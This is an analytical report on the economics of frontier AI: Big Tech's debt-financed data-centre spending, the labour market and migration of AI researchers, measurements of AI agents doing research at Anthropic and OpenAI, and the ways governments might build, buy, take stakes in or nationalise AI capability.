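Until recently, the largest technology companies paid for data centres out of their profits and had plenty left over. In the third quarter of 2026, however, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow, which is the cash a business generates from its operations minus its capital expenditure. It was minus $33.5 billion at Amazon, minus $9.1 billion at Alphabet and minus $2.1 billion at Meta, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report. A year earlier, the three had a combined surplus of $36.4 billion. It was Meta's first negative quarter since the company went public in 2012. Microsoft still had a surplus of $18.6 billion.

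Some of this is temporary, because Alphabet's quarter included a fine from the European Commission and the cost of stocking chips that it plans to sell. The minus $42.4 billion often cited for Amazon covers the twelve months to September, according to Globes' *הנתון שמסביר מה מבהיל כל כך את וול סטריט* (2026), so it is not comparable with the other companies' quarterly numbers.

Over the first nine months of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent $556.9 billion on capital projects, more than the $542.9 billion in cash their operations generated. It was the first such shortfall in records that begin in 2011. Operating cash flow rose 29% to a record, but capital expenditure doubled. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) reports that the five cut share buybacks by 83% to save cash.

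They are borrowing to cover the difference. The five sold an average of $28 billion of US corporate bonds a year between 2020 and 2024, and $121 billion in 2025, according to CNA's *Analysts revise AI hyperscaler debt forecasts after Amazon bond sale* (2026). The Bank of England expects hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the AI sector as a whole is now borrowing more in a year than most governments, including Britain's.

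The US Federal Reserve, whose wider definition includes other companies building computing infrastructure, counted $680 billion of such debt issued by October, about five times the total for all of 2023. Schroeder (2026), in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*, reports that this is nearly a third of all borrowing by financially sound companies outside the financial sector, up from under 6% three years ago.

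Companies also take on obligations that are less visible than bonds. They sign long leases on unbuilt data centres, promise to buy electricity and chips, and guarantee other firms' loans. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. The Bank of England puts hyperscalers' total exposure, including ordinary debt, at more than $4 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). The companies will receive chips, buildings and power in return for much of this, and the payments are spread over many years, so the total is not a forecast of losses. The danger is that they must keep paying even if customers want less AI than they expected.

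Some of the money also returns to the investor. A cloud company or chipmaker invests in a smaller AI firm, which spends the money on computing power or chips from that investor. The investor records a sale, and the smaller firm's growth raises the value of its stake. Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of pre-tax income in the second quarter that came mainly from its investments in Anthropic, a large customer of its data centres. In the same quarter, Amazon's free cash flow over the previous twelve months turned negative. The gain on Anthropic counted as income, but Amazon could not spend it on servers unless it sold the shares.

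Lenders have become more selective. In February, investors offered nearly five dollars for every dollar of bonds that hyperscalers wanted to sell, but by July they offered less than two, according to CNA's *Hyperscaler debt binge pushes yields up as investor demand cools* (2026). Yet Microsoft drew about $115 billion in offers for the $25 billion of bonds it sold at the end of October. The same week, the rating agency S&P Global changed its outlook for Meta's credit rating to negative and predicted a cash shortfall of $71 billion in 2027, which Meta disputes. Meta also announced plans to raise up to $97.5 billion by selling shares to buyers including its chip suppliers Nvidia and AMD. Most of the later shares will have no voting rights, so Mark Zuckerberg will keep control of the company while outside investors take on more of the risk.

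The best argument for the companies' borrowing is customer demand. Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39% in the third quarter, Google's more than doubled, and Microsoft's finance chief said customers still wanted more than the company could supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). If that continues, the borrowing will look sensible in a few years. But strong demand today is weaker evidence of demand for the sites that will open in 2028, and some of today's customers are AI firms that themselves depend on investors' money.

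### If investment fell

In one week of November, companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in market value before recovering part of it, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* (2026). A longer slump would probably hurt OpenAI and Anthropic first, because they depend on investors for the cash to rent computing power. The Federal Reserve thinks the largest technology firms might absorb losses that smaller ones could not survive, but it also warns that their exposure could be much larger than their balance sheets suggest. The most likely result is therefore more concentration among companies, with the richest buying weaker developers or dictating terms to them.

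Governments would gain some bargaining power, because a company that cannot borrow cheaply has more reason to accept public loans, guarantees or even a government shareholder, along with the conditions attached. States might also hope to buy machines at a discount, as buyers did with fibre-optic cable after the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, to which the Federal Reserve compares the current boom. The comparison is weaker for machines, because fibre stays useful for decades, while Alphabet expects its servers and network equipment to last about six years. Those make up 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure. The other 35% goes on data centres, which would be the better bargain because they last between seven and 40 years.

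A slump would damage public finances too. The largest US banking groups have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data centre developers and related borrowers, according to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026). Pension funds and insurers also hold AI debt. ANI's *Bank of England says AI investment boom raises financial risks* (2026) reports that governments' budget forecasts increasingly assume AI will raise productivity, so investors who lose confidence in AI might also lose some confidence in government bonds.

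Less borrowing by AI companies could make public debt cheaper. The Bank of England warned in November that their borrowing might push up interest rates for everyone, including governments. The saving might be slight, though, because the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) had found little evidence in July that AI firms were crowding out other borrowers.

An investment slump would not by itself put governments ahead, because they start so far behind. If private investment in US AI companies fell by 90% from its 2025 level, it would still be nearly five times what the federal government put into AI contracts and grants in 2024. If the four largest spenders halved their capital expenditure, they would still spend about 110 times the federal budget for non-defence AI research. To take the lead during a slump, a government would have to raise its own spending many times over, probably while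 its tax revenue was falling.

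## Where the researchers work

Investors' money pays for people as well as chips. Most AI researchers start out in universities, and the best-documented point in their careers is the first job after a doctorate. The Computing Research Association asks computing departments in the United States and Canada about it every year, and Stanford HAI has charted the answers for new AI doctorates:

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry's share |
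|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

The shares leave out graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or in some other position. With them included, industry's share for 2024 is just under 63%.

Industry's share of graduates has fallen by 12 percentage points since 2022, although companies hired slightly more of them than before. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), academia took all of the growth, but by the counts, 66 of the 80 extra graduates went there.

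Stanford HAI thinks these figures are evidence against a "brain drain" from universities. They are weaker evidence than they look, because they record only graduates' first jobs. A graduate who takes a two-year university post and then joins OpenAI still counts as academic, and a student who leaves for a company before graduating does not count at all. The survey also gives every graduate equal weight, although companies compete hardest for a small number of them.

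The long-run movement of researchers to companies is much larger than the recent reversal. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that about 21% of new AI doctorates went to industry in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. Companies' hiring of AI professors rose eightfold from 2006.

Government has never been a large employer of new AI PhDs in North America. It hired nine in 2024, 2% of the total, up from two in 2021. China's state institutes appear to matter more. Government institutions there produced about 25% of the country's computer-science papers on AI in 2024, compared with at most 13% in the United States, according to Stanford HAI. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, contributed to five of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, as many as Microsoft. Papers are a poor guide to who can train a frontier model,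 though, and companies build nearly all frontier models in China too.

### Why researchers gather in a few companies

Pay is the most obvious reason researchers work at companies rather than in government. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, across a staff of roughly 4,000. The General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar US federal employees, has a maximum of $197,200 in 2026, according to the Office of Personnel Management. OpenAI's average stock award is more than seven times that maximum, and its employees also receive salaries.

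The comparison is imperfect. OpenAI's $1.5 million average includes staff who do no research, may be inflated by a few very large awards, and depends on the company keeping its valuation. A few federal posts also fall outside the General Schedule and pay more. But even if a typical researcher got a third of the average, the stock alone would be worth about two and a half times the General Schedule maximum.

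The pay gap is very large at the top. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. Per year, that is more than 300 times the federal maximum. Deitke had left a doctoral programme at the University of Washington before finishing, so he is among the people the graduate survey does not cover.

Universities have always paid less than companies, so pay can't be the whole explanation. Compute has become a second reason, because researchers who want to know how a training method behaves at large scale have to test it at that scale, and few academics can afford to.

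A third reason is that companies have stopped publishing much of what they know. By Stanford HAI's count, papers written by industry alone made up 19 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2022 but only six of those from 2024, even as industry's share of notable models kept growing. The ranking may change as citations build up, but the drop fits with developers not disclosing the size and training of their models. People now more or less have to take a job at one of the firms that make the best current models to learn how those models work.

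Companies with well-known researchers attract investment, which they spend on chips, and the chips attract more researchers. A company can raise this money before it has anything to sell. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab with a group of former colleagues and raised about $2 billion in July 2025, months before the company's first product.

Computing departments in the United States and Canada had 6,683 academic staff in 2024–25 and expect to have 7,501 two years later. However, the Computing Research Association expects the most growth in postdoctoral posts, which are temporary and usually involve little teaching. The more serious loss to universities, which is harder to see in the totals, may be of professors who have recently worked on a very large model and can teach students how to do it.

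Governments lose potential examiners to AI companies, and their testing institutes have to recruit from the same small pool as the companies they examine. An official who has never trained a large model will struggle to judge a developer's claim that its model is safe. In December 2025 the US Office of Personnel Management announced a "Tech Force" of about 1,000 technologists on two-year terms, with pay of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. That may attract people early in their careers, but it is unlikely to attract many who already have an offer from a frontier developer.

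### Where countries train researchers, and where they end up

Historically, China has trained many leading AI researchers and the United States has employed them. The *Global AI Talent Tracker*, by the think tank MacroPolo, traced where researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had studied and worked. In 2022, 47% of them had earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, while American institutions employed 42% and Chinese ones 28%. In 2019, the employment shares were 59% and 11%, so China was already keeping or winning back many more of the people it trained.

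Most leading Chinese researchers who had moved to the United States stayed. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, looked up 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found in 2025 that 87 still did.

The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone, according to Lynch. The country's net flow of AI scholars (arrivals minus departures) fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's 12-month rolling average.

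The United States still gains more people than it loses, and its net gain in 2025 was the largest of any country in the data. Britain was next at 5.2, followed by Saudi Arabia at 3.1. Canada had a net loss of 7.1 and India a net loss of 16.9. Stanford HAI describes India as turning from an exporter of talent into an absorber. India is moving in that direction, but it still lost more people than it gained in 2025. Departures are falling as well as arrivals, so researchers seem to be moving between countries less.

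These figures come from the data company Zeki, which identifies people by their papers, datasets and models. They leave out talent in China, so they can't show how the competition for researchers between China and the United States is going. A person's move probably becomes visible only with their next publication, so the most recent year could look worse than it was.

The stock of researchers also changes slowly. Zeki counted 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, more than four times as many as in India, which was second. If the net flow is a monthly figure, as the rolling average suggests, the peak inflow in 2022 was about 3,900 people a year, under 2% of that stock. A collapse in arrivals would take years to show in the total. It would matter sooner if the missing arrivals included an unusually large share of the best researchers, but the counts don't measure quality.

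Visa rules explain part of the fall. Foreign students earned 55% of the AI-related software doctorates that American universities awarded in 2024, and 67% of the master's degrees. Stanford HAI expects these numbers to decline because the federal government has revoked student visas and discouraged foreign enrolment. In September 2025 President Trump also imposed a $100,000 payment on new petitions to bring in workers from abroad on the H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers.

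The net flow had been shrinking since 2022, so the 2025 rules cannot be the only cause. Technology companies cut hiring after the pandemic boom, and other countries have made themselves more attractive to researchers.

The visa payment is also harder on university laboratories than on frontier developers. A developer can treat $100,000 as a small addition to a researcher's pay, but for a university laboratory it is about a seventh of an average federal AI grant. A rule meant to protect American workers may therefore push the foreign researchers who still come to the United States towards companies.

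### Whether talent decides the race

People in the industry often claim that whoever employs most of the few hundred exceptional researchers will win the race. The enormous pay offers make sense only if companies believe something like this. The record since 2021 supports a weaker version of the claim.

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, with a tiny fraction of Google's staff and computers. They brought mostly know-how, including experience building GPT-3, one of the first very large language models. Anthropic now has the top-scoring model on the Artificial Analysis index.

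Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025, although the company owned one of the world's largest stocks of chips. That summer Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals, and by November 2026 its model ranked above the best Chinese one. The improvement can't be credited to the new staff alone, since Meta's computing power was also growing quickly, but the earlier failure suggests that chips are not enough without the right people.

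Lynch recounts that DeepSeek's R1 model briefly matched the top American model in February 2025. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced about 200 researchers behind five DeepSeek papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. A country can evidently reach the frontier without attracting the world's most sought-after researchers, provided it trains enough good ones. DeepSeek did not stay level with the top American model, but Chinese developers generally attribute their difficulties to a shortage of chips rather than researchers.

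A lead that depends on people is also easy to lose. California courts do not enforce clauses that forbid employees to join a competitor, so a researcher can leave one San Francisco laboratory and start at another within days. Researchers may not take documents with them, but they remember which experiments failed. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, two co-founders of Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI in January 2026, less than a year after their company launched. These moves keep American developers close to one another in capability. They help foreign competitors less, and China reduces the benefit further by limiting its own researchers' travel.

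Talent and compute are difficult to separate because good researchers get more out of a given number of chips and go where the chips are. If either is the deeper cause, it is probably compute, because a company with money and machines can hire a team in a summer, while a team without them has to spend its first months looking for investors and a cloud contract. The balance may shift again if AI systems can do the researchers' work.

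### Agents that do part of the research

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by writing code, running it and fixing the errors. The two leading developers have each published measurements of how much of their own research is now done by agents, but they measured different things.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype of what it calls the R&D Automation Index, an attempt to estimate what share of its research and development AI leads. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic went through internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 an AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

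By August, 26% of the work had reached AL4, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the records and acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-produced work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). No standard method exists, so another developer's 26% could mean something quite different.

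The index also measures who does the work, which is different from how fast research goes. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The two findings are compatible. If agents did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, the remaining 74% would take as long as before, and the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The Decoder reports that the slow part at Anthropic is now people reviewing code.

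In the September edition of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI describes using an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at individual tasks that staff had given them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed and dropped those whose outcome was unclear. It counted anyone in the research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure.

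The follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 18 November, estimates how often agents finished without help:

| Kind of task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work, March | 23% |
| Two to four hours of human work, October | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work, March | 13% |
| Four to eight hours of human work, October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
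| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that serve models | 25% |

Some of the improvement may come from staff learning which tasks to hand over, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes. The dropped cases could also bias the figures in either direction. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern" able to do some tasks that take a skilled researcher days. This is consistent with a failure rate of 65% on tasks that take a person less than a day only because an intern works under direction. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data needed at least one human intervention.

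OpenAI also asked its staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports 101 respondents. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. The choices were hypothetical, so the answers are weak evidence of what staff would actually give up. Still, respondents were willing to lose a larger share of their colleagues than of their compute, which counts against the idea that people are the scarcest input.

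Most research ideas still come from people. OpenAI's researchers credited humans with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, some pre-training staff said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Staff also complained that agents have poor judgement about which experiments are worth running, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

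Anthropic has tested that kind of judgement by comparing Claude's choice of next step with the human's at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's choice held up 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). People are most likely to choose badly at difficult moments, so the test probably overstates Claude's judgement somewhat.

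Outside observers disagree about how significant this is. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, considers it credible that AI is speeding up the improvement of training methods, but finds it hard to tell by how much. Many of the available tests have no human results for comparison, and their problems often differ from real frontier work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show agents managing much shorter tasks than benchmarks had led forecasters to expect. This is a good objection to the forecasts but a weaker one to the trend, since OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

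Agents are probably too expensive to help universities and governments catch up soon. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. That is three times the top General Schedule salary and most of an average federal AI grant. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but an outside laboratory would have to pay close to list price.

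Anthropic has described a possible future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. A government short of specialists could then, in principle, buy AI agents instead. But it would be buying them from the companies that had hired the specialists, and it would usually get an older model than those companies use themselves. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to a 2024 model combined with a mid-career human engineer.

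## What governments can build or take over themselves

A government that did not want to depend on these companies could try to train a frontier model itself. *Sovereign by necessity*, by the University of Surrey academics Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), works out what that would take for a country with no frontier developer of its own. Most of its estimates apply to richer countries too.

### What a state would need

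Chips are the largest expense in developing a model, at half to two-thirds of the cost. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, which Woodward and Rogoyski treat as the normal size for frontier work in 2026, costs $3–5 billion. Estimates for a single model are much lower, at hundreds of millions of dollars for the 2026 generation and $1–3 billion by late 2027, because they include only the part of the chips' working life used for that model. That accounting works for a company that already runs a large fleet of chips, but a government starting from nothing has to buy the whole cluster or rent one from the companies it is trying to do without. Any government other than the American one also needs chips that Washington could withhold.

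A cluster of that size draws 130–180 megawatts. Woodward and Rogoyski count Europe's industrial electricity prices, which are about double America's, as a handicap, but the effect is small. An extra ten cents per kilowatt-hour on 150 megawatts would add about $130 million a year, a few per cent of the price of the chips. Getting connected to power is harder, because the power and cooling equipment takes years to install.

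Research staff account for another quarter to half of development costs. A ministry could get around its own pay scale by contracting a university or a company, as most public programmes do, but much of what the researchers learned would then stay with the contractor. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that money alone can buy the know-how the leading laboratories have built up.

Governments are better placed on scientific data. The presidential order behind the Genesis Mission, a US programme to use AI in science, describes federal scientific datasets as the world's largest such collection (Federal Register, 2025). These datasets are valuable for a model of fusion reactors, but a general-purpose model learns mostly from the web. Much of the collection also needs work before AI can use it. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who runs the programme, said in FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission,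 Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that making data downloadable does not make it ready for AI. His teams have prepared hundreds of datasets so far.

Time is probably the hardest requirement to meet, because the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, a budget that covers a whole run today would cover about a twelfth of one in two years, and public building projects often take longer than that. Britain's planned £750 million national supercomputer is due in 2030.

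### Can a state always build last year's model?

Falling costs make it easier for governments to build their own models. Better algorithms halve the computation needed to reach a given level of capability about every eight months, and newer chips reduce the cost further. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a developer could spend less than $10 million in 2026 to reproduce a model that cost tens of millions in 2023. They conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model, although its adversaries may have something newer.

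Whether a government can match last year's leading model depends on the size of its computing cluster. If the computation needed to match a given model halves every eight months, about 35% of the original requirement remains after a year. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025, so matching it a year later should take about 1.8 × 10²⁶. Japan's public AI cluster, ABCI 3.0, has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). If it ran at 40% of its peak speed and did nothing else, it would need more than two years, and Grok 4 would be over three years old by then. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips would need about seven weeks.

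A less ambitious target is more feasible. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to pre-train V3, released in December 2024, on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. ABCI could supply that many chip-hours in 19 days. Final runs took 12–23% of research compute at the two other Chinese developers for which estimates exist. If DeepSeek's share was similar, the whole project, including experiments, might have occupied ABCI for three to five months. This suggests that a well-staffed government laboratory with a modest machine could follow an open-weight leader quite closely.

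A state needs skilled staff as much as it needs computing hardware. The eight-month halving reflects what the best developers have learned, and the American ones no longer publish much of it. A state benefits only if someone publishes the methods or its own researchers rediscover them. By mid-2026 the leading Chinese models were three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones, according to Prabhakar and colleagues, so a follower can be less than a year behind. But companies with experienced researchers and a commercial reason to hurry built those models, and no government laboratory has matched them. The claim therefore holds only for a state that has a large cluster, access to published methods and a capable team, and few states have all three.

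Most other governments would do better to download last year's open-weight model than to build a similar one. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 as an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and recommends running it on at least 64 linked chips. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country could set up its own computers to run such models for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and adapt one to a national language for less than $10 million. Nobody else can cut off a government's access to weights stored on its own computers. Building a model from scratch gives a government more control over the training data and gives its staff experience, but it costs much more.

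A lag of a few months can still matter in cybersecurity. When British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance. An older model can sort security logs and review code well, but it would be a weak defence against an attacker using a newer one.

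### The main public programmes

The Genesis Mission is the US government's largest civilian AI effort. It began in November 2025 and aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). The plan is to connect the Energy Department's supercomputers, data and laboratories in one platform and use it on 26 problems that range from fusion energy to predicting water supplies.

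In December 2025 the Department of Energy signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI, Nvidia and AMD. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) describes the agreements as memorandums of understanding, which usually record an intention to cooperate and don't commit either side to spending money. Some signatories already had projects with the national laboratories, while others had only answered a public request for information. The department has since set up a consortium, which had about 70 members by November 2026.

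| Genesis Mission money | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| First awards, December 2025 | $320 million | Mostly the department's regular budget |
| Call for research projects, March 2026 | $294 million | Mostly the department's regular budget |
| Commitments by about 15 federal agencies | Over $5 billion | The agencies' budgets |
| Commitments by industry | $2.5 billion | Computing time, access to models and other contributions |
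| White House request for an AI and quantum office, fiscal 2027 | $1.2 billion | Both chambers of Congress rejected it |
| Senate draft for fiscal 2027 | Up to $467.8 million | Not yet law |

Little of this was new public money. IFP, a Washington think tank, traced most of the first two items to existing annual budgets and some to the 2025 budget law, which gave the department $150 million for civilian AI in science and $115 million for its nuclear weapons agency. That $265 million could have covered at most 43% of the awards, and the true share is probably closer to a quarter because the weapons agency runs its security projects separately. The first awards also included $79 million for SciDAC, a scientific computing programme started in 2001.

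The $5 billion includes more than $1.3 billion that the Defense Department expects to commit from its fiscal 2027 budget, according to AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). Companies' contributions are partly in kind. Google's $40 million, for example, consists of cloud credits and AI tokens (the units in which companies sell model use), which cost Google less than their list price. Gil has denied reports that his office is taking money from other research to pay for Genesis. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) describes large budget cuts facing the agencies that lead the AI work, which makes the reports easy to understand.

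The Genesis order calls for "scientific foundation models", which learn from data in a particular field, and for agents that test hypotheses and automate research. Genesis does not aim to build a frontier model, and companies contribute the general-purpose models. The first awards gave Argonne National Laboratory $30 million for a consortium to develop the scientific models, according to Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*. That is about 6% of what OpenAI spent on its final training runs in 2024. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. The 12 largest of the October awards share $159 million and include work on geothermal reservoirs, rare-earth extraction and a database of RNA structures, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission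 Phase II Projects*.

IFP thinks the department has taken on too much. The order likens the programme to the Manhattan Project, but IFP points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while the programme has 26. IFP also suggests that the government should coordinate and reduce risk for others, because industry spends much more on computing. This seems right for frontier models, though the planned Solstice machine would be large enough to train one if the department chose to.

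Europe's plans come closer to frontier scale. The European Union's InvestAI programme hopes to raise €200 billion, mostly from private investors, and to set up four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. The European Commission wants them used to train very large models. Five such sites would together have fewer chips than the roughly 550,000 that Woodward and Rogoyski count at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, and the chips would be imported. Companies and researchers would use the gigafactories as computing centres, so Europe would still need a developer that could build a frontier model in them.

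Britain has raised its public AI computing capacity about tenfold, and a group of British firms is building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier cluster draws 25–35 times as much. British officials do not claim to be aiming for the frontier.

Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which about 70% of national AI projects had a foreign partner and four-fifths of those partners were American. More than half of the world's "sovereign" AI projects therefore rely to some extent on an American organisation.

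### Acquiring what companies have built

Buying access to a company's model is the quickest route, and most governments take it. It gives them a current model without training one, and they need only a budget, secure computers and staff who can judge what they are buying. But the supplier can refuse some uses, and its own government can cut off foreign customers, as the US government did in June. A presidential memorandum that month told US national-security agencies to use several suppliers and to keep operational control of their own systems. This makes an agency less vulnerable to any one company, but only a few companies make frontier models.

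Governments can also become shareholders in AI companies. In the United States, a Senate bill called the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would require certain AI companies to transfer 50% of their shares to a public fund. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a seven-member commission would run the fund, which would have voting rights and board seats and pay money out to the public. President Trump has also discussed government stakes with AI companies, but the White House had released no details by July. The federal government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel.

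Owning shares gives a government profits, information and, with enough votes, influence over who runs the company, but shares are expensive. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one funding round in May 2026, about 20 times what the US government spent on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025. Forcing companies to hand over shares would avoid the cost, but the Congressional Research Service warns that companies or their shareholders may challenge this as unconstitutional.

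It could also drive away staff, who receive much of their pay in shares. If OpenAI met the requirement by issuing new shares to the government, existing shareholders would each own half as much of the company. An average stock award of $1.5 million would then be worth about $750,000 if the company's total value stayed the same. Employees could move to a firm the law did not cover. A government that owned half of a developer would also lose money whenever its own regulators delayed the next model.

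Governments more commonly take smaller stakes in AI companies. Britain's £500 million sovereign AI fund supports domestic start-ups, but it is too small to buy much of a frontier developer. Chinese government investors often get some decision-making rights with their shares. Of the Chinese AI firms that received both state and private venture capital, 71% got the state money first, so the government's choices may have guided private investors.

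Governments can compel a company without owning any of it. The Defense Production Act, a US law from 1950, lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'. The Biden administration used it in 2023 to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the act gives the government more power over the order in which companies do their work than over how they do it. Compulsion works best for obtaining things that already exist, such as test results or computing time, and for stopping something, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5. It is much less useful for getting new research from people who object, because they can resign.

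Nationalisation would give the state the weights, the software and the legal right to decide what happens to them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, and interprets it as contingency planning. Belfield considers nationalisation very unlikely in the United States. Buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, taking them without fair payment would meet fierce legal and political opposition, and the government has not carried out a large nationalisation for decades.

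The government might also get less than it expected. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, so a state that took over either one would get rental contracts with cloud companies. To take over Google DeepMind, it would have to separate the lab from Alphabet or take over Alphabet too. The model weights would be outdated within a year, and the government would struggle to build the next model if the researchers left.

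Many researchers probably would leave. Belfield writes that protecting a model from foreign intelligence agencies might require staff to be citizens and undergo intrusive checks on their finances and private lives. They might work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones or ordinary office software, and need approval to attend conferences abroad. He expects such rules to hurt recruitment, retention and the speed of research. The June order was a small example of such restrictions, because it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department exempted them for the more specialised model, Mythos.

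Beijing could take over an AI laboratory more easily than Washington could. According to the Cairo Review, Beijing will probably steer companies instead, because a state laboratory that lost its best engineers could fall behind even with privileged access to computers.

### A joint project with allies

Belfield instead proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading companies, which would build very large clusters and train frontier models. The allies would include Britain, some European Union countries, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. Belfield prefers to compare it with the F-35 fighter programme, because frontier AI has military uses and CERN's research does not. Allies help pay for the F-35, which an American company builds under American leadership,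 and those that contribute more get earlier access and more of the work.

The partnership would begin with a pilot project to train one frontier model. Companies would already have ordered the best chips available, so the partners would commit to buying the next generation and use them to build a cluster. If the pilot went well, they would repeat it on a larger scale and later absorb the remaining private and national projects, perhaps by making chipmakers sell their best chips only to the partnership. The clusters would be in the United States, and US security services would guard them. The US government would probably make the final decisions, but allies could object or withdraw.

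Belfield compares private, national and allied projects on seven qualities and puts them in order for each:

| Quality | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Private | National | Allied |
| Secure | National | Allied | Private |
| Safe | Allied | National | Private |
| Legitimate | Allied | National | Private |
| Peaceful | Allied | Private | National |
| Non-adversarial | Allied | Private | National |
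| Hard to misuse | Allied | Private | National |

"Legitimate" here means that people widely accept the process as fair and that the process shares the benefits broadly. "Non-adversarial" means that it avoids a race in which developers cut corners, and "peaceful" means that other states are less likely to respond with threats or force.

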